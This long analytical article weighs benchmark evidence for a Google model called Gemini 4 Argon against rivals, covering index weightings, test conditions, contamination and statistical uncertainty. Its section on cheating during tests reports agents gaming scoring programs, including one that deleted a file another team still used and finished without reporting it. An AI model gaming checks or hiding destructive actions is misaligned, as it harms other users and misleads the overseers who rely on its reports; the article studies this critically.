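Argon answered 50% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 15%, so its score should be 50 − 0.15 × 50 = 42.5. Artificial Analysis reports 42. Astra answered 63% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 51%, so its score should be 63 − 0.51 × 37 = 44.1, but the reported score is 43. Rounding in the published percentages can explain both differences.

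The two scores are almost the same, but the models got there very differently. Out of 1,000 questions, the results would look like this:

| | Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 500 | 630 |
| Wrong | 75 | 189 |
| Declined or only partly answered | 425 | 181 |
| Correct share of right and wrong answers | 87% | 77% |

Astra gives 130 more correct answers than Argon, but also 114 more wrong ones. A user who can spot mistakes easily, for example because the answer is code they can run, would do better with Astra. On these figures, Argon is the better choice once a wrong answer does more than about 1.14 times as much harm as a correct one does good, as a wrong dosage or a made-up court case might.

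Argon's hallucination rate of 15% was the lowest of any model scoring at least 45 on the index, but its accuracy was 5 points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's. The lower accuracy could come from declining to answer rather than from having less knowledge, because a model that declines when it is unsure also loses the correct answers it would have guessed.

This caution helped Argon considerably in the overall ranking. The index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 5%, rather than using the combined AA-Omniscience score. Argon gets 5.0 points for accuracy and 4.25 for not hallucinating, a total of 9.25. Astra gets 6.3 and 2.45, a total of 8.75. Astra is therefore half a point behind on this part of the index, although its combined AA-Omniscience score is slightly higher.

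If Artificial Analysis put the full 15% on accuracy, Argon would drop to about 51 and Astra would rise to about 54. The tie therefore depends on giving models separate credit for declining to answer instead of guessing. That seems sensible for a general index, since users often can't tell when a model is guessing, but someone who disagrees has good grounds to rank Astra higher.

Argon also gains about half a point on Astra from AutomationBench-AA and loses 0.2 points on Terminal-Bench. Across the three tests it leads by nearly a point, so Astra must lead by roughly that much across the other seven, allowing for rounding in the totals.

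### Version 5 of the index

The tie lasted less than a month. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the index, on which Argon fell behind both OpenAI models:

| Model | Version 4.3.2 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52 | 55 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 |

The scores in the two columns can't be compared with each other because only 35% of version 5 consists of tests carried over unchanged. Another 35% consists of revised tests, such as a shorter and cleaner set of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and 30% is new. Opus 5.5 scored 58 on both versions by coincidence.

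Fable 5.1's score fell from 66 on 1 September to 53 less than a week later, after Artificial Analysis replaced several easier tests in version 4.3. Comparing Fable's earlier 66 with Argon's 53 would have made Argon look far behind, although the two models were level on the same version. The firm launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 for comparisons over time.

The models' relative positions can be compared within each version, and Argon fell from level with Astra to 7 points behind. The two new tests explain much of this change, because both involve work in which Google's own table already showed Argon was weak.

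FrontierCode 2.0, from the AI company Cognition, has a weight of 15%. Models must write changes to real open-source projects, which are graded on whether the project's maintainers would accept them. Code that works can still fail, for instance if it breaks one of the project's essential requirements. Opus 5.5 scored 46% and Astra 42%. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) gives Argon's score as 25.7%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a free model that was 18 points behind Argon on the overall index, scored higher, at 28%. This test accounts for about 2.4 points of Argon's 7-point deficit to Astra.

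Astra also led the other new test, Terminal-Bench Science, with 63%. This test also has a 15% weight, so if Argon was 10.5 points behind, as in Google's table, it fell another 1.6 points behind Astra overall. Artificial Analysis also dropped AA-LCR, a test of long documents, an area where Argon was well ahead of Astra in Google's results.

The simpler explanation for Argon's drop in version 5 is its weakness in coding and command-line work. Version 5 also relies more on private tests, which now carry 60% of the weight, so the drop could mean that Argon's earlier score came partly from training on public questions. There is little evidence for this, since two of Argon's best results, on AutomationBench-AA and AA-Omniscience, are on private tests.

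Argon scored 46 on the revised AA-Omniscience, up from 42, and its hallucination rate fell from 15% to 4%. The new questions may partly explain the improvement, although models on average scored 2 points lower on them. Google may also have changed Argon between the September preview and the general release.

### Carbon, Fable 5.2 and Neon

Argon scored 50 on version 5 and ranked sixth, behind five models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google was still third among the labs, but it moved to first one day later, when Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave Google's next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, a score of 59. That was 1 point ahead of Opus 5.5 and 9 ahead of Argon. Carbon was then available only to selected users, as Argon had been in September.

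Carbon improved most where Argon had been weak. Its presentation rating on AA-Briefcase was 293 points higher than Argon's, enough to win about 84 of 100 comparisons between the two. It also replaced Argon at the top of AutomationBench-AA. On AA-Omniscience, Carbon's accuracy was 10 percentage points higher than Argon's, but its hallucination rate was 11%, so Argon kept the lowest hallucination rate of any model.

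Carbon soon lost its lead. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* listed it first with 65. On 18 November, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, a cheaper model than Carbon. Neon scored 61 and came third, behind Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Carbon scored 60, one point more than in October, probably because Artificial Analysis had regraded the physics test for version 5.0.1.

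The claim that Google was back among the top three labs held up better than Argon's ranking. Argon's last dated position was sixth, on 27 October. Since then, Carbon, Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Neon have all ranked above it. If the five models already ahead stayed there, Argon could be no higher than tenth by 18 November. 智东西's *奇袭GPT-6.2！谷歌迄今最强Gemini登场，7周内第四发，RSI时代真来了* (2026) also lists GPT-6.2 Sol among the models that Neon beat. If Sol scored more than 50, Argon would be eleventh or lower.

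Google also replaced Argon with Neon in the Gemini app only about five weeks after Argon arrived there, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*.

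## The doubters' case: strong test scores, weaker work in practice

On the day Google announced Argon, Bloomberg reported that some Google employees were sceptical of it. According to Schoon (2026), in *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'*, they had found that the model's performance in real use did not always match its benchmark scores and that it could struggle in some cases. Google stood by the model's performance.

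The Bloomberg story is based on what Google employees saw when they used the model. Their observations have some value because almost nobody else had used it by 30 September, and an engineer who knows a codebase well can recognise a change that works but doesn't belong there. But outsiders can't repeat the employees' tasks, and the employees used a version from before the general release on 13 October.

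Doubts soon came from outside Google too. In *Gemini 4 Argon relance le débat sur la fiabilité des benchmarks*, Nacer (2026) writes that an evaluation by Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses, raises questions about Argon's behaviour in real situations.

### How much the employees' doubts count for

Google employees often complain about the company's AI. *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks*, published by 404 Media in June, quotes one employee who put the number of anti-AI memes on an internal message board over the past year in the high hundreds or thousands. The employee said the number rises whenever Google announces a product or updates a model. Some scepticism was therefore likely on 30 September, however good Argon was.

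On the other hand, employees had recently been right about a Google model. The Next Web's *Google's next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule* reports that ten current and former employees told Bloomberg in August that the model was months late because its coding fell short of internal goals. Google dropped its planned Pro model the following month. This also counts slightly in Argon's favour, since it suggests Google was willing to hold back a model that coded badly.

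Employees may also judge code by standards that benchmarks don't measure. Slashdot's *Google's Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up On AI Coding*, which quotes an earlier Bloomberg story, describes a clash between AI researchers who want to move fast and senior engineers with strict standards for code quality. A change can pass every automatic test and still fall short of a senior engineer's standards, so the high score and the complaint could both be accurate.

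The complaint could also mean either that Argon does worse at work than on tests, or that its drop is larger than its rivals'. Probably every model does worse at work, because real requests are vaguer and real projects messier than test tasks. If Argon and Opus 5.5 both drop 20 points, a buyer should expect less from each but can still trust their order. The rankings are misleading only if Argon drops more than its rivals do. Employees who compared Argon with its published scores, and not with a rival on the same jobs, would have evidence of a drop but not of an unusually large one.

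### Training for the kind of task that tests contain

Coding models learn partly by trial and error. During training, the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the model is adjusted to make the behaviour that led to higher scores more likely. This requires tasks that a program can score, such as fixing a known bug, where a set of tests passes once the bug is gone. Many coding benchmarks consist of the same kind of task.

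The model gets better at whatever the scoring program rewards. For a bug fix, that means passing the tests. An engineer also wants a small change that follows the project's conventions and doesn't break anything the tests don't cover. If no program scores these qualities, training does little to encourage them, and benchmark scores can rise faster than usefulness even if nobody cheats.

Choosing between versions of a model can also inflate its score. Suppose a company has ten versions, each with a true pass rate of 74%. It tests each one on a different set of 100 tasks and releases the one with the best score. Each score has a standard error of 4.4 points, and the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard errors too high, so the company would typically report about 81%. In practice the versions usually face the same tasks, which makes the effect smaller.

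The best evidence that Argon was trained for the test is the contrast between two coding results. Argon led its rivals on DeepSWE, where a code change has to work, but fell far behind Opus 5.5 and Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, where the project's maintainers also have to find the change acceptable. Training that rewarded working code and little else would produce this pattern, but so would a general weakness on harder projects. Argon was also far behind on FrontierSWE, which makes the second explanation at least as likely.

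### Test material in the training data

Companies train models on enormous amounts of text from the web, and benchmark tasks and their solutions often end up there. A model that has seen a task's solution may reproduce it without being able to solve a new task of the same kind. If a model's true pass rate is p and it has memorised the solutions to a share c of the tasks, its expected score is

c + (1 − c)p

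A model with a true success rate of 70% that had memorised a fifth of the tasks would score 76% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7).

Even a modest leak of test tasks into training data could change the order of models that are close together. Argon scored 77.9 on DeepSWE and Opus 5.5 scored 74.2. If Argon's true rate were also 74.2, memorising about one task in seven would explain its whole lead. This assumes that Opus 5.5 had memorised nothing, and there is no reason to think Anthropic's training data is cleaner than Google's.

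Comparing results on public and private tests can help show whether leaked test material raised a model's scores. Argon ranked first on the private AutomationBench-AA, so leaks are an unlikely explanation for its strength in office work, but that result doesn't rule them out for the coding tests.

Another check is to change the task slightly. The developer Simon Willison informally tests new models by asking them to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and the test is now so well known that AI companies could train for it. Willison (2026) describes Dylan Castillo's investigation of whether they do. Castillo combined eight animals with six vehicles to get 48 prompts and ran each prompt three times on seven models, for a total of 1,008 drawings. Two other models helped evaluate the results. Argon wasn't among the seven because Google had not yet announced it.

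The same design would work for Argon. Suppose a model's drawings of pelicans average 62 across all vehicles, its drawings of bicycles average 58 across all animals, and all its drawings average 60. A pelican on a bicycle should then score about 62 + 58 − 60 = 60. If it scores 85, the company has probably trained on that combination. For a coding benchmark, a tester could rename the functions, change the requested behaviour slightly and see whether Argon's score falls more than its rivals' do.

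### Cheating during the test

A model can also get a high score by tricking the scoring program. The US standards agency NIST warns that the ability to run code gives agents many new opportunities to solve evaluation tasks in unintended ways, and that other evaluators have already caught models cheating.

One of Google's smaller models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, often games the system. Gray Swan, the security firm behind the prompt injection test in Google's table, launched a public tracker of risky model behaviour at the start of December. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Flash gamed the system in 62.8% of scenarios and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%. The test has only 25 scenarios, with each variant repeated five times, but the standard error for Flash is about 10 points, so chance can't explain a 62-point gap.

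In one of the test's examples, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. A scoring program that measured only free space would still count this as a success.

This is indirect evidence about Argon, because Flash is a different model. Gray Swan also designed its scenarios to tempt models into cheating, so the 62.8% figure doesn't measure how many of Flash's ordinary benchmark results come from cheating. But OpenAI and Anthropic models took the seven best places, so the problem is more common in some companies' models than in others. These results give testers a good reason to read the records of Argon's runs as well as its scores.

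### Google's own figures

Google's strongest evidence that Argon is good at more than tests comes from its own use of the model. Agentic code submissions rose by more than 35%, rollbacks fell by nearly a third, and the Chrome team finished months of restructuring in weeks.

But these figures compare Argon with whatever the engineers used before. Google's earlier models scored far lower on the Intelligence Index, so Argon could be a big improvement for Google's engineers even if, as the doubters say, it falls well short of its scores in practice.

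It isn't clear that Argon caused the whole improvement. To measure its effect, Google would need a control group of similar engineers who did similar work over the same period without Argon. Without that comparison, Google can't separate Argon's effect from that of other changes made at the same time. For example, the public version of Google's Antigravity coding agent gained search and better editing in September. If engineers inside the company got similar upgrades, their submissions might have risen even with the old model.

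Computing power is another possible cause. In the Bloomberg story that Slashdot quotes, a former employee said engineers often hit capacity limits when they tried to use the internal AI coding tools. If Google gave Argon more capacity, engineers could submit more code simply because they waited less. The former employee also said that Google considers AI use in performance reviews, which gives engineers a reason to use an agent for work they would otherwise have done by hand. Agentic submissions could then rise by 35% while total output hardly changed.

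The rollback figure depends on what fell by a third. Suppose engineers made 1,000 agentic submissions before Argon and later undid 30 of them, a rollback rate of 3%. With 35% more submissions, the two readings give these results:

| | Submissions | Rollbacks | Rollback rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Argon | 1,000 | 30 | 3.0% |
| After, if the number of rollbacks fell by a third | 1,350 | 20 | 1.5% |
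| After, if the rate fell by a third | 1,350 | 27 | 2.0% |

Either result would be good for Google, but the first means the failure rate halved. Both could be too favourable, because some faults take weeks to appear and the newest code has had the least time to fail. Engineers could also lower the rate by splitting their work into smaller changes, which are less likely to need undoing.

More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished work either. Before Argon existed as a product, a Google employee quoted in Futurism's *Enough's Enough* said that AI had removed the bottleneck in writing code, but that testing, build times and human review had become the new ones. If Google's 35% increase is in changes that reviewers approved, it is a real gain unless reviewers became less careful. If it is in changes sent for review, some of the increase may just be changes still waiting for approval.

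Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more restrained than the company's announcement. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of Google's AI research and development, although AI is automating some parts of it. The finding doesn't cover all of Google's engineering, but it fits the employee's description, in which one step gets much faster but the full job does not.

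### A small test by outside users

Real Python, a website that teaches the Python programming language, tried Argon on five small tasks around the time of the model's general release. *Gemini 4 Argon Draws a Python Reading a Book* describes the tasks, which were to write a program that draws a snake with a book, write a small command-line tool, name the latest version of Python, add an option to an existing script, and answer a question about a function that doesn't exist.

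The command-line tool shows how modern a model's Python is. The site counts how many newer language features the code uses, then gives a feature score, which is the latest Python version for which the code passes every required check. The script task tests whether a model leaves alone what it wasn't asked to change. The 50-line script works but has ten places that are easy to tidy up, such as an unused import or a typo in a comment, and the request doesn't mention any of them.

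Real Python has given the same tasks to 27 models. These are the results for Argon, its main rivals and Google's previous large model:

| Model | Newer features used | Feature score | Unrelated edits | Total time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 12 of 15 | Python 3.10 | 0 | 1 min 11 s | $0.06 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 of 15 | Python 3.10 | 0 | 1 min 31 s | $0.32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12 of 14 | Python 3.12 | 0 | 2 min 58 s | $0.36 |
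| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 12 of 14 | Python 3.12 | 0 | 2 min 13 s | $0.18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 12 of 15 | Python 3.12 | 0 | 3 min 45 s | $0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 of 11 | Python 3.10 | 0 | 3 min 4 s | about $0.08 |

Argon was the fastest and cheapest of these six and wrote more modern code than Astra. Argon used as many newer features as Fable 5.1 but got a lower feature score, so it must have failed a required check for a later version of Python.

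These results neither support the doubters nor do much to refute them. Each model got only one run. Argon's lead of three features over Astra is about 1.2 standard errors if the 15 checks count as independent, and checks on a single program probably aren't. Argon made no unrelated edits in the script task, which is welcome but common, since 20 of the 27 models made none. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra made three, although it ranks well above Argon on the Intelligence Index, so a general ranking evidently misses some behavior that matters to programmers.

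The tasks are also far too short to test the main worry. All five together took Argon just over a minute, but its clearest weakness in Google's own table is on long engineering projects.

### A study that could settle it

A randomised trial on real work would be the best way to settle the question. Several companies would take jobs from their backlogs and assign each one at random to Argon, Opus 5.5 or Astra, all in the same harness. The engineers and reviewers wouldn't know which model wrote the code. Researchers would record whether reviewers accepted each change, how many hours of human work it needed and whether anyone had to undo it within, say, two months.

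They would also need to run the same models on standard benchmarks. If Argon matched Opus 5.5 on the benchmarks but fell clearly behind in the trial, the doubters would be right in the way that matters to a buyer. If all three models did worse at work by about the same amount, the employees' complaint would be true but not specific to Argon.

Suppose reviewers in such a trial accept about half of all changes. Researchers would then need about 390 jobs per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two models at the usual 5% significance level, and about 1,570 per model to detect a 5-point difference. Giving every model the same jobs would reduce these numbers, because differences in difficulty between jobs would cancel out. Google's engineers could probably supply enough jobs quickly, but the company would have to let them use its rivals' models.

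The Remote Labor Index is a partial substitute. AI agents attempt real freelance projects, and people judge whether the results are at least as good as a professional's, so the index covers qualities that an automatic test would miss. But a freelance project usually has a self-contained brief, whereas a Google engineer works in a huge shared codebase with years of history. A good score for Argon would weaken the general claim that it is better at tests than at work, but Google's employees could still be right about their own jobs.

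## Are the scores in Google's table comparable?

Google measured only some of the scores in its table. The Stochastic Parrot found that Google ran Argon's tests itself for ten of the 19 rows, while Argon's scores in the other nine came from someone else. Many of the rivals' scores probably came from elsewhere too. A single row can therefore combine scores from Google, a public leaderboard and Anthropic. Such a row can still be informative, but the gaps between its scores partly reflect differences in how the models were run.

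### Who produced the numbers

Google's notes on its earlier models show how it usually fills in such a table. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* says that Google counts one attempt per task for its own models and averages several runs on small tests. For rival models, it uses the scores their developers report at the highest reasoning setting available. If a developer hasn't published a score, Google may run the model itself. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026) also uses outside leaderboards, including one for Vals AI's finance test.

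If Google used the same method for Argon, public leaderboards should contain some of the rivals' numbers but not Argon's, at least on the tests that Google ran itself. Both Terminal-Bench rows fit this pattern. The likely origins of four rows are:

| Row | Argon's score | Rivals' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index | Vals AI | Vals AI |
| Vals Finance Agent v2 | Probably Vals AI | Probably Vals AI |
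| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Google | Public leaderboard, at least for Astra |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Google | Astra's from the public leaderboard, Opus 5.5's probably from Anthropic |

The data company Snorkel AI helps fund Terminal-Bench and publishes the benchmark's results. Its page *Terminal-Bench 4.0* gives Astra 58.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 68.1% on Terminal-Bench Science, matching Google's table. Argon's 57.6% on the science test would have put it third, but the page lists Fable 5.1 third with 40.0%. Argon is also missing from the 23 results for Terminal-Bench 4.0, although the page ranks it on several other tests. Google therefore almost certainly ran Argon on both tests itself.

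Google may have run each Terminal-Bench-Science task three times, as the benchmark's makers do. With 70 tasks, that makes 210 runs, and Argon's 57.6% corresponds to 121 successes out of 210.

Every score on the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard is consistent with five runs of each of the 66 tasks, or 330 runs in total. Argon's 57.4% is not, because 189 successes would give 57.3% and 190 would give 57.6%. Google must have used at least seven runs per task or a different set of tasks. Extra runs would make the score steadier but no higher on average, while leaving out tasks could favour Argon.

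### How test conditions change a score

Changing the harness can affect a model's score by as much as the gap between two models. On Terminal-Bench's 2.1 leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 69.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 66.1% in Terminus 2, a general-purpose agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 70.3% in Terminus 2, which put it 4.2 points ahead of Opus in the same harness but only 0.6 points ahead of Opus in Claude Code.

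*Terminal-Bench*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports performance for each combination of model and agent because the choice of agent can make such a difference. On the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard, Anthropic's models run in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, so Google wasn't giving Argon special treatment if it used its own agent. The leaderboard ran Gemini 3.8 Flash in a third-party agent, mini-SWE-agent, which may have put Google's model at a disadvantage.

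The reasoning setting can have an even larger effect. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of long jobs on a computer desktop, Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5 at 44.3% on "max" and 36.9% on "high". That 7.4-point gap is larger than Argon's lead in any of its three narrow wins. A careless comparison could mistake such a gap for a difference between models, but Google usually avoids this by using rivals' scores at their highest setting. Argon's highest setting is called "high", so comparing it with rivals on "high" would be unfair to them.

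Time and length limits matter most for models that write a lot. Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows eight hours per task, and according to Terminal-Bench's announcement, the best models now rarely or never run out of time. But Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes hit the time limit or exceeded its maximum output. A setting that allows longer output might have helped, but the testers hadn't switched it on. Artificial Analysis tested Argon with a new Google feature that pauses a long response and resumes it in a later request, so that Argon could keep reasoning without the connection timing out. A tester who didn't use this feature might get a lower score.

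Changes like these don't affect all models equally. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench removed eight tasks, revised about 20 and reset the time, memory and processor limits. These are the scores for three older models on both versions:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.7 | 53.9 | +11.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.6 | 37.3 | +2.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 34.1 | 44.5 | +10.4 |

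GPT-5.6 Sol was half a point ahead of Fable 5 on the old version and 7 points behind on the new one. Chance or different settings may explain some of this shift, but it is a good reason not to mix scores from two versions. Terminal-Bench's makers require new runs after such a change.

The number of attempts can also differ within one comparison. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* compares Gemini's score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, based on one attempt per problem, with other models' scores from the website MathArena, which were the best of 32. This difference favoured the other models, so unequal conditions don't always help the company that publishes the table.

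Some evidence also suggests that companies usually report their own scores honestly. Epoch AI compared developers' results on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with its own runs of models released between 2023 and 2025. Most of the results agreed closely, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation was rare. This makes deliberate exaggeration less likely, but it is weaker evidence that scores on agentic tests are comparable. Those tests can involve a command line, a file system and an eight-hour time limit, so more conditions can vary than on GPQA.

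### Three sets of scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0

Terminal-Bench 4.0 is the best row for checking Google's numbers, because two other sets of results exist:

| Who published the scores | Argon | Opus 5.5 | Astra | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 57.4 | 66.4 | 58.2 | – |
| Public leaderboard | – | 64.8 | 58.2 | 61.8 |
| Artificial Analysis | 57 | 60 | 59 | 64 |

Opus 5.5 leads Argon by 9 points in Google's table but by only 3 in Artificial Analysis's run. Nearly all of the difference comes from Opus 5.5, which scored lower in Artificial Analysis's run. Argon's score is almost the same in both, so there is no sign that Google's set-up inflated it.

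Google lists Opus 5.5 at 66.4%, while the leaderboard has it at 64.8%. Over 330 runs, that is a difference of five successes (219 versus 214), which could easily arise by chance. Google's usual method suggests that 66.4% is Anthropic's own result, though it could also come from an earlier version of the leaderboard. In either case, Google used the highest of the three available scores for Opus 5.5, and a lower one would have made Argon look better.

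The drop from 64.8% to 60% is harder to explain by chance. Snorkel AI gives the leaderboard score a margin of 3.1 points for variation between runs. This is probably a 95% range, with a standard error of about 1.6 points, because one standard error could be at most 2.6 points with 330 runs. If Artificial Analysis's result varied as much between runs, the difference between the two scores would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the actual difference of 4.8 points is about twice that.

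The harness may explain the difference. The leaderboard ran Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, while Artificial Analysis gives all models the same tools and instructions. But Sonnet 5.5 also ran in Claude Code on the leaderboard, and it scored 2 points higher in Artificial Analysis's run, so the shared harness evidently doesn't lower every Claude model's score. It may suit Opus 5.5 less well than Sonnet 5.5, or chance may have lowered one score and raised the other.

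Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) also compares models in a shared harness, Terminus 2. Opus 5.5 scored 87.64% and Astra 87.27%. Version 2.1 has 89 tasks, and the scores fit three runs of each, so Opus 5.5 was ahead by one successful run out of 267. This seems to support the idea that Opus 5.5 loses its advantage outside Claude Code, but the test is probably too easy to separate the models clearly. Gemini 3.8 Flash was only about 6 points behind Opus 5.5, compared with 46 points on the version 4.0 leaderboard.

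The leaderboard scores are more useful to a programmer who would use Opus 5.5 in Claude Code. Artificial Analysis's conditions are closer to those of a company that plans to use several models in its own software, so its scores are more useful there. Opus 5.5 is ahead of Argon in both sets, by between two and six of the 66 tasks.

### The missing rivals

Google compared Argon with Astra, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, but left out Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which came out on 28 and 29 September, just before Google announced Argon. On Artificial Analysis's index, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3 points higher than Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1 point lower.

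Including them couldn't have turned any of Argon's losses into wins, but it might have cost Argon some first places:

- DeepSWE and Vibe Code Bench are the most exposed, because Argon led the included models by only 3.7 and 1.6 points. If a missing model had beaten Argon on both, Argon's 13 outright wins would have become 11.
- The tie with Astra on CWE-bench could also have become a loss.
- The Vals Index would still have had Argon ahead of Sonnet 5.5, by 68.90 to 67.04.
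- AutomationBench would probably have stayed with Argon, since it beat Sonnet 5.5 by 7 points on Artificial Analysis's version.
- On Harvey's legal test, a missing model would have needed almost three times the score of the best included rival.

The most visible change would have been on Terminal-Bench 4.0. On the public leaderboard, both missing models scored higher than the 57.4% that Google reports for Argon, and so did Fable 5.1, with 57.9%. With those figures, Argon would have ranked last of six, although Argon, Fable 5.1, Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were all within one task of each other.

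Google had practical reasons to leave out such new models. It was probably well into its own testing when they appeared, since 字母榜 reports that Argon was on LMArena, a site where people compare models, by 15 September under the name "3.8 Flash". Google relies on outside leaderboards for part of its table, and they take time to add a model. To run the tests itself, Google would have had to set up 19 benchmarks, some with tasks that can take hours. It may also have wanted to compare only flagships, and Sonnet is a tier below Opus.

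Those reasons hold for the 30 September table but are weaker for the 13 October one. The table published with the general release still had the same three rivals, as Actu Alt Plus reported, although Sonnet 5.5 was by then 15 days old. Opus 5.5 had been included in the September table eight days after its release. A two-week delay may have been unavoidable for a few rows, but Google could have added the missing models where scores existed and left the other cells blank. The October table's set of rivals was therefore incomplete, even if most of Argon's first places would have survived a complete one.

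### Which wins could be luck

Google presents DeepSWE as a win for Argon on real software work, with a score of 77.9% against 74.2%. If the test had 100 tasks and each model faced a different set, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 points, well above Argon's 3.7-point lead.

The models face the same tasks, which removes some of the uncertainty in comparing them. Tasks that both solve, or both fail, don't show which is better. If Argon solves 78 of 100 tasks and Opus 5.5 solves 74, and only one of them succeeds on 20 of those tasks, then Argon solved 12 of the 20 and Opus 5.5 solved eight. If the two models were equally good, Argon would still solve 12 or more of the 20 about a quarter of the time, the same chance as getting 12 or more heads in 20 coin tosses.

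A four-task lead is stronger evidence when the models disagree on fewer tasks. The evidence for Argon is strongest if it solves everything that Opus 5.5 solves plus four more. Even then, if the models were equally good, all four disagreements would favor Argon one time in 16, or about 6% of the time. A single run of 100 tasks therefore can't establish a lead of this size at the usual 5% level.

A useful way to compare the rows is to work out how many tasks a test would need before the gap reached about two standard errors. The figures below treat each score as a pass rate and assume that the models faced separate tasks:

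| Row | Gap in points | Rival | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Argon ahead** | | | |
| Vals Index | 1.9 | Opus 5.5 | 4,630 |
| Vibe Code Bench | 1.6 | Best rival | 2,430 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 3.7 | Opus 5.5 | 1,020 |
| AutomationBench | 8.8 | Opus 5.5 | 245 |
| GraphWalks | 12.4 | Astra | 84 |
| Harvey Legal Agent | 12.9 | Best rival | 51 |
| **Argon behind** | | | |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 9.0 | Opus 5.5 | 222 |
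| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 10.5 | Astra | 161 |

These numbers are lower when both models attempt the same tasks. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, meaning that they tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks but often differ, the test needs half as many tasks. The Vals Index figure is only a rough guide because the index combines several tests of different sizes.

Argon's leads on the Vals Index, Vibe Code Bench and DeepSWE don't pass this check unless those tests are far larger than most agentic benchmarks. Argon may well be slightly better on all three, but the scores alone are weak evidence of that.

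Argon's lead on AutomationBench is probably too large to be due to chance. Artificial Analysis's version has 657 workflows, and on a test of similar size, chance would be very unlikely to produce an 8.8-point gap. The legal lead would be large enough even on a test with only about 50 tasks, and the lead over Astra on GraphWalks would be large enough with fewer than 100. Argon's lead over Astra in resisting prompt injection is also fairly safe. An attack success rate of 0.7% requires at least 134 attempts, and a 7.8-point gap would be hard to get by luck with that many, unless most of them were variations on a few attacks.

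The harness can still account for part of a large lead, and it is unclear who ran the rival models on the legal test. But using a different harness changed Opus 4.7's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by less than 4 points, and raising a score from 6.7 to 19.6 would take a much larger effect.

Argon's losses are also less certain than they look. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks and Terminal-Bench Science has 70, so neither is large enough on its own to settle the gaps in Google's table, even if shared tasks halve the number needed. The leaderboard's margins of error can understate this uncertainty because they cover only variation between runs. Google's Android team gives a better idea of the uncertainty in its own 30-task coding benchmark, where Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* lists Astra at 28.0%, with a range from 13.3% to 42.0%.

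## Do other independent rankings agree?

Other rankings put Argon anywhere from first place to below 15th. In mid-October it was first on the Vals Index and fifth on Agent Arena. In late November it was second on a leaderboard for everyday chat but outside the top 15 on one for coding. Part of this spread is due to newer models, and the rest depends mainly on how much coding a ranking includes and how its makers combine the results.

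### The Vals Index

Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026) covers finance, coding, legal and tax work, and weights each sector by its share of US economic output:

index = (8.0 × finance + 5.6 × coding + 1.2 × legal + 0.5 × tax) / 15.3

The numbers in front of the sectors are percentages of GDP, so the four sectors together make up about 15% of the economy. A sector's score is the plain average of its tests. Six of the eight tests are private. The sector scores below are calculated from Vals AI's results of 25 November:

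| Sector | Weight | What the tests involve | Argon | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 52.3% | Financial research, building models in Excel | 71.3 | 71.8 | 66.6 |
| Coding | 36.6% | Command-line jobs, web applications, moving code to another language | 69.1 | 74.7 | 71.7 |
| Legal | 7.8% | Research in case law, Harvey's legal tasks | 41.0 | 29.9 | 23.3 |
| Tax | 3.3% | US corporate tax questions | 49.2 | 44.5 | 20.7 |
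| **Index** | | | **67.4** | **68.7** | **63.6** |

Vals AI calls this weighting a "vast oversimplification". The weighting uses the whole information sector, which includes telecoms and film, as a stand-in for software work. A sector can also be large without models being able to do much of its work.

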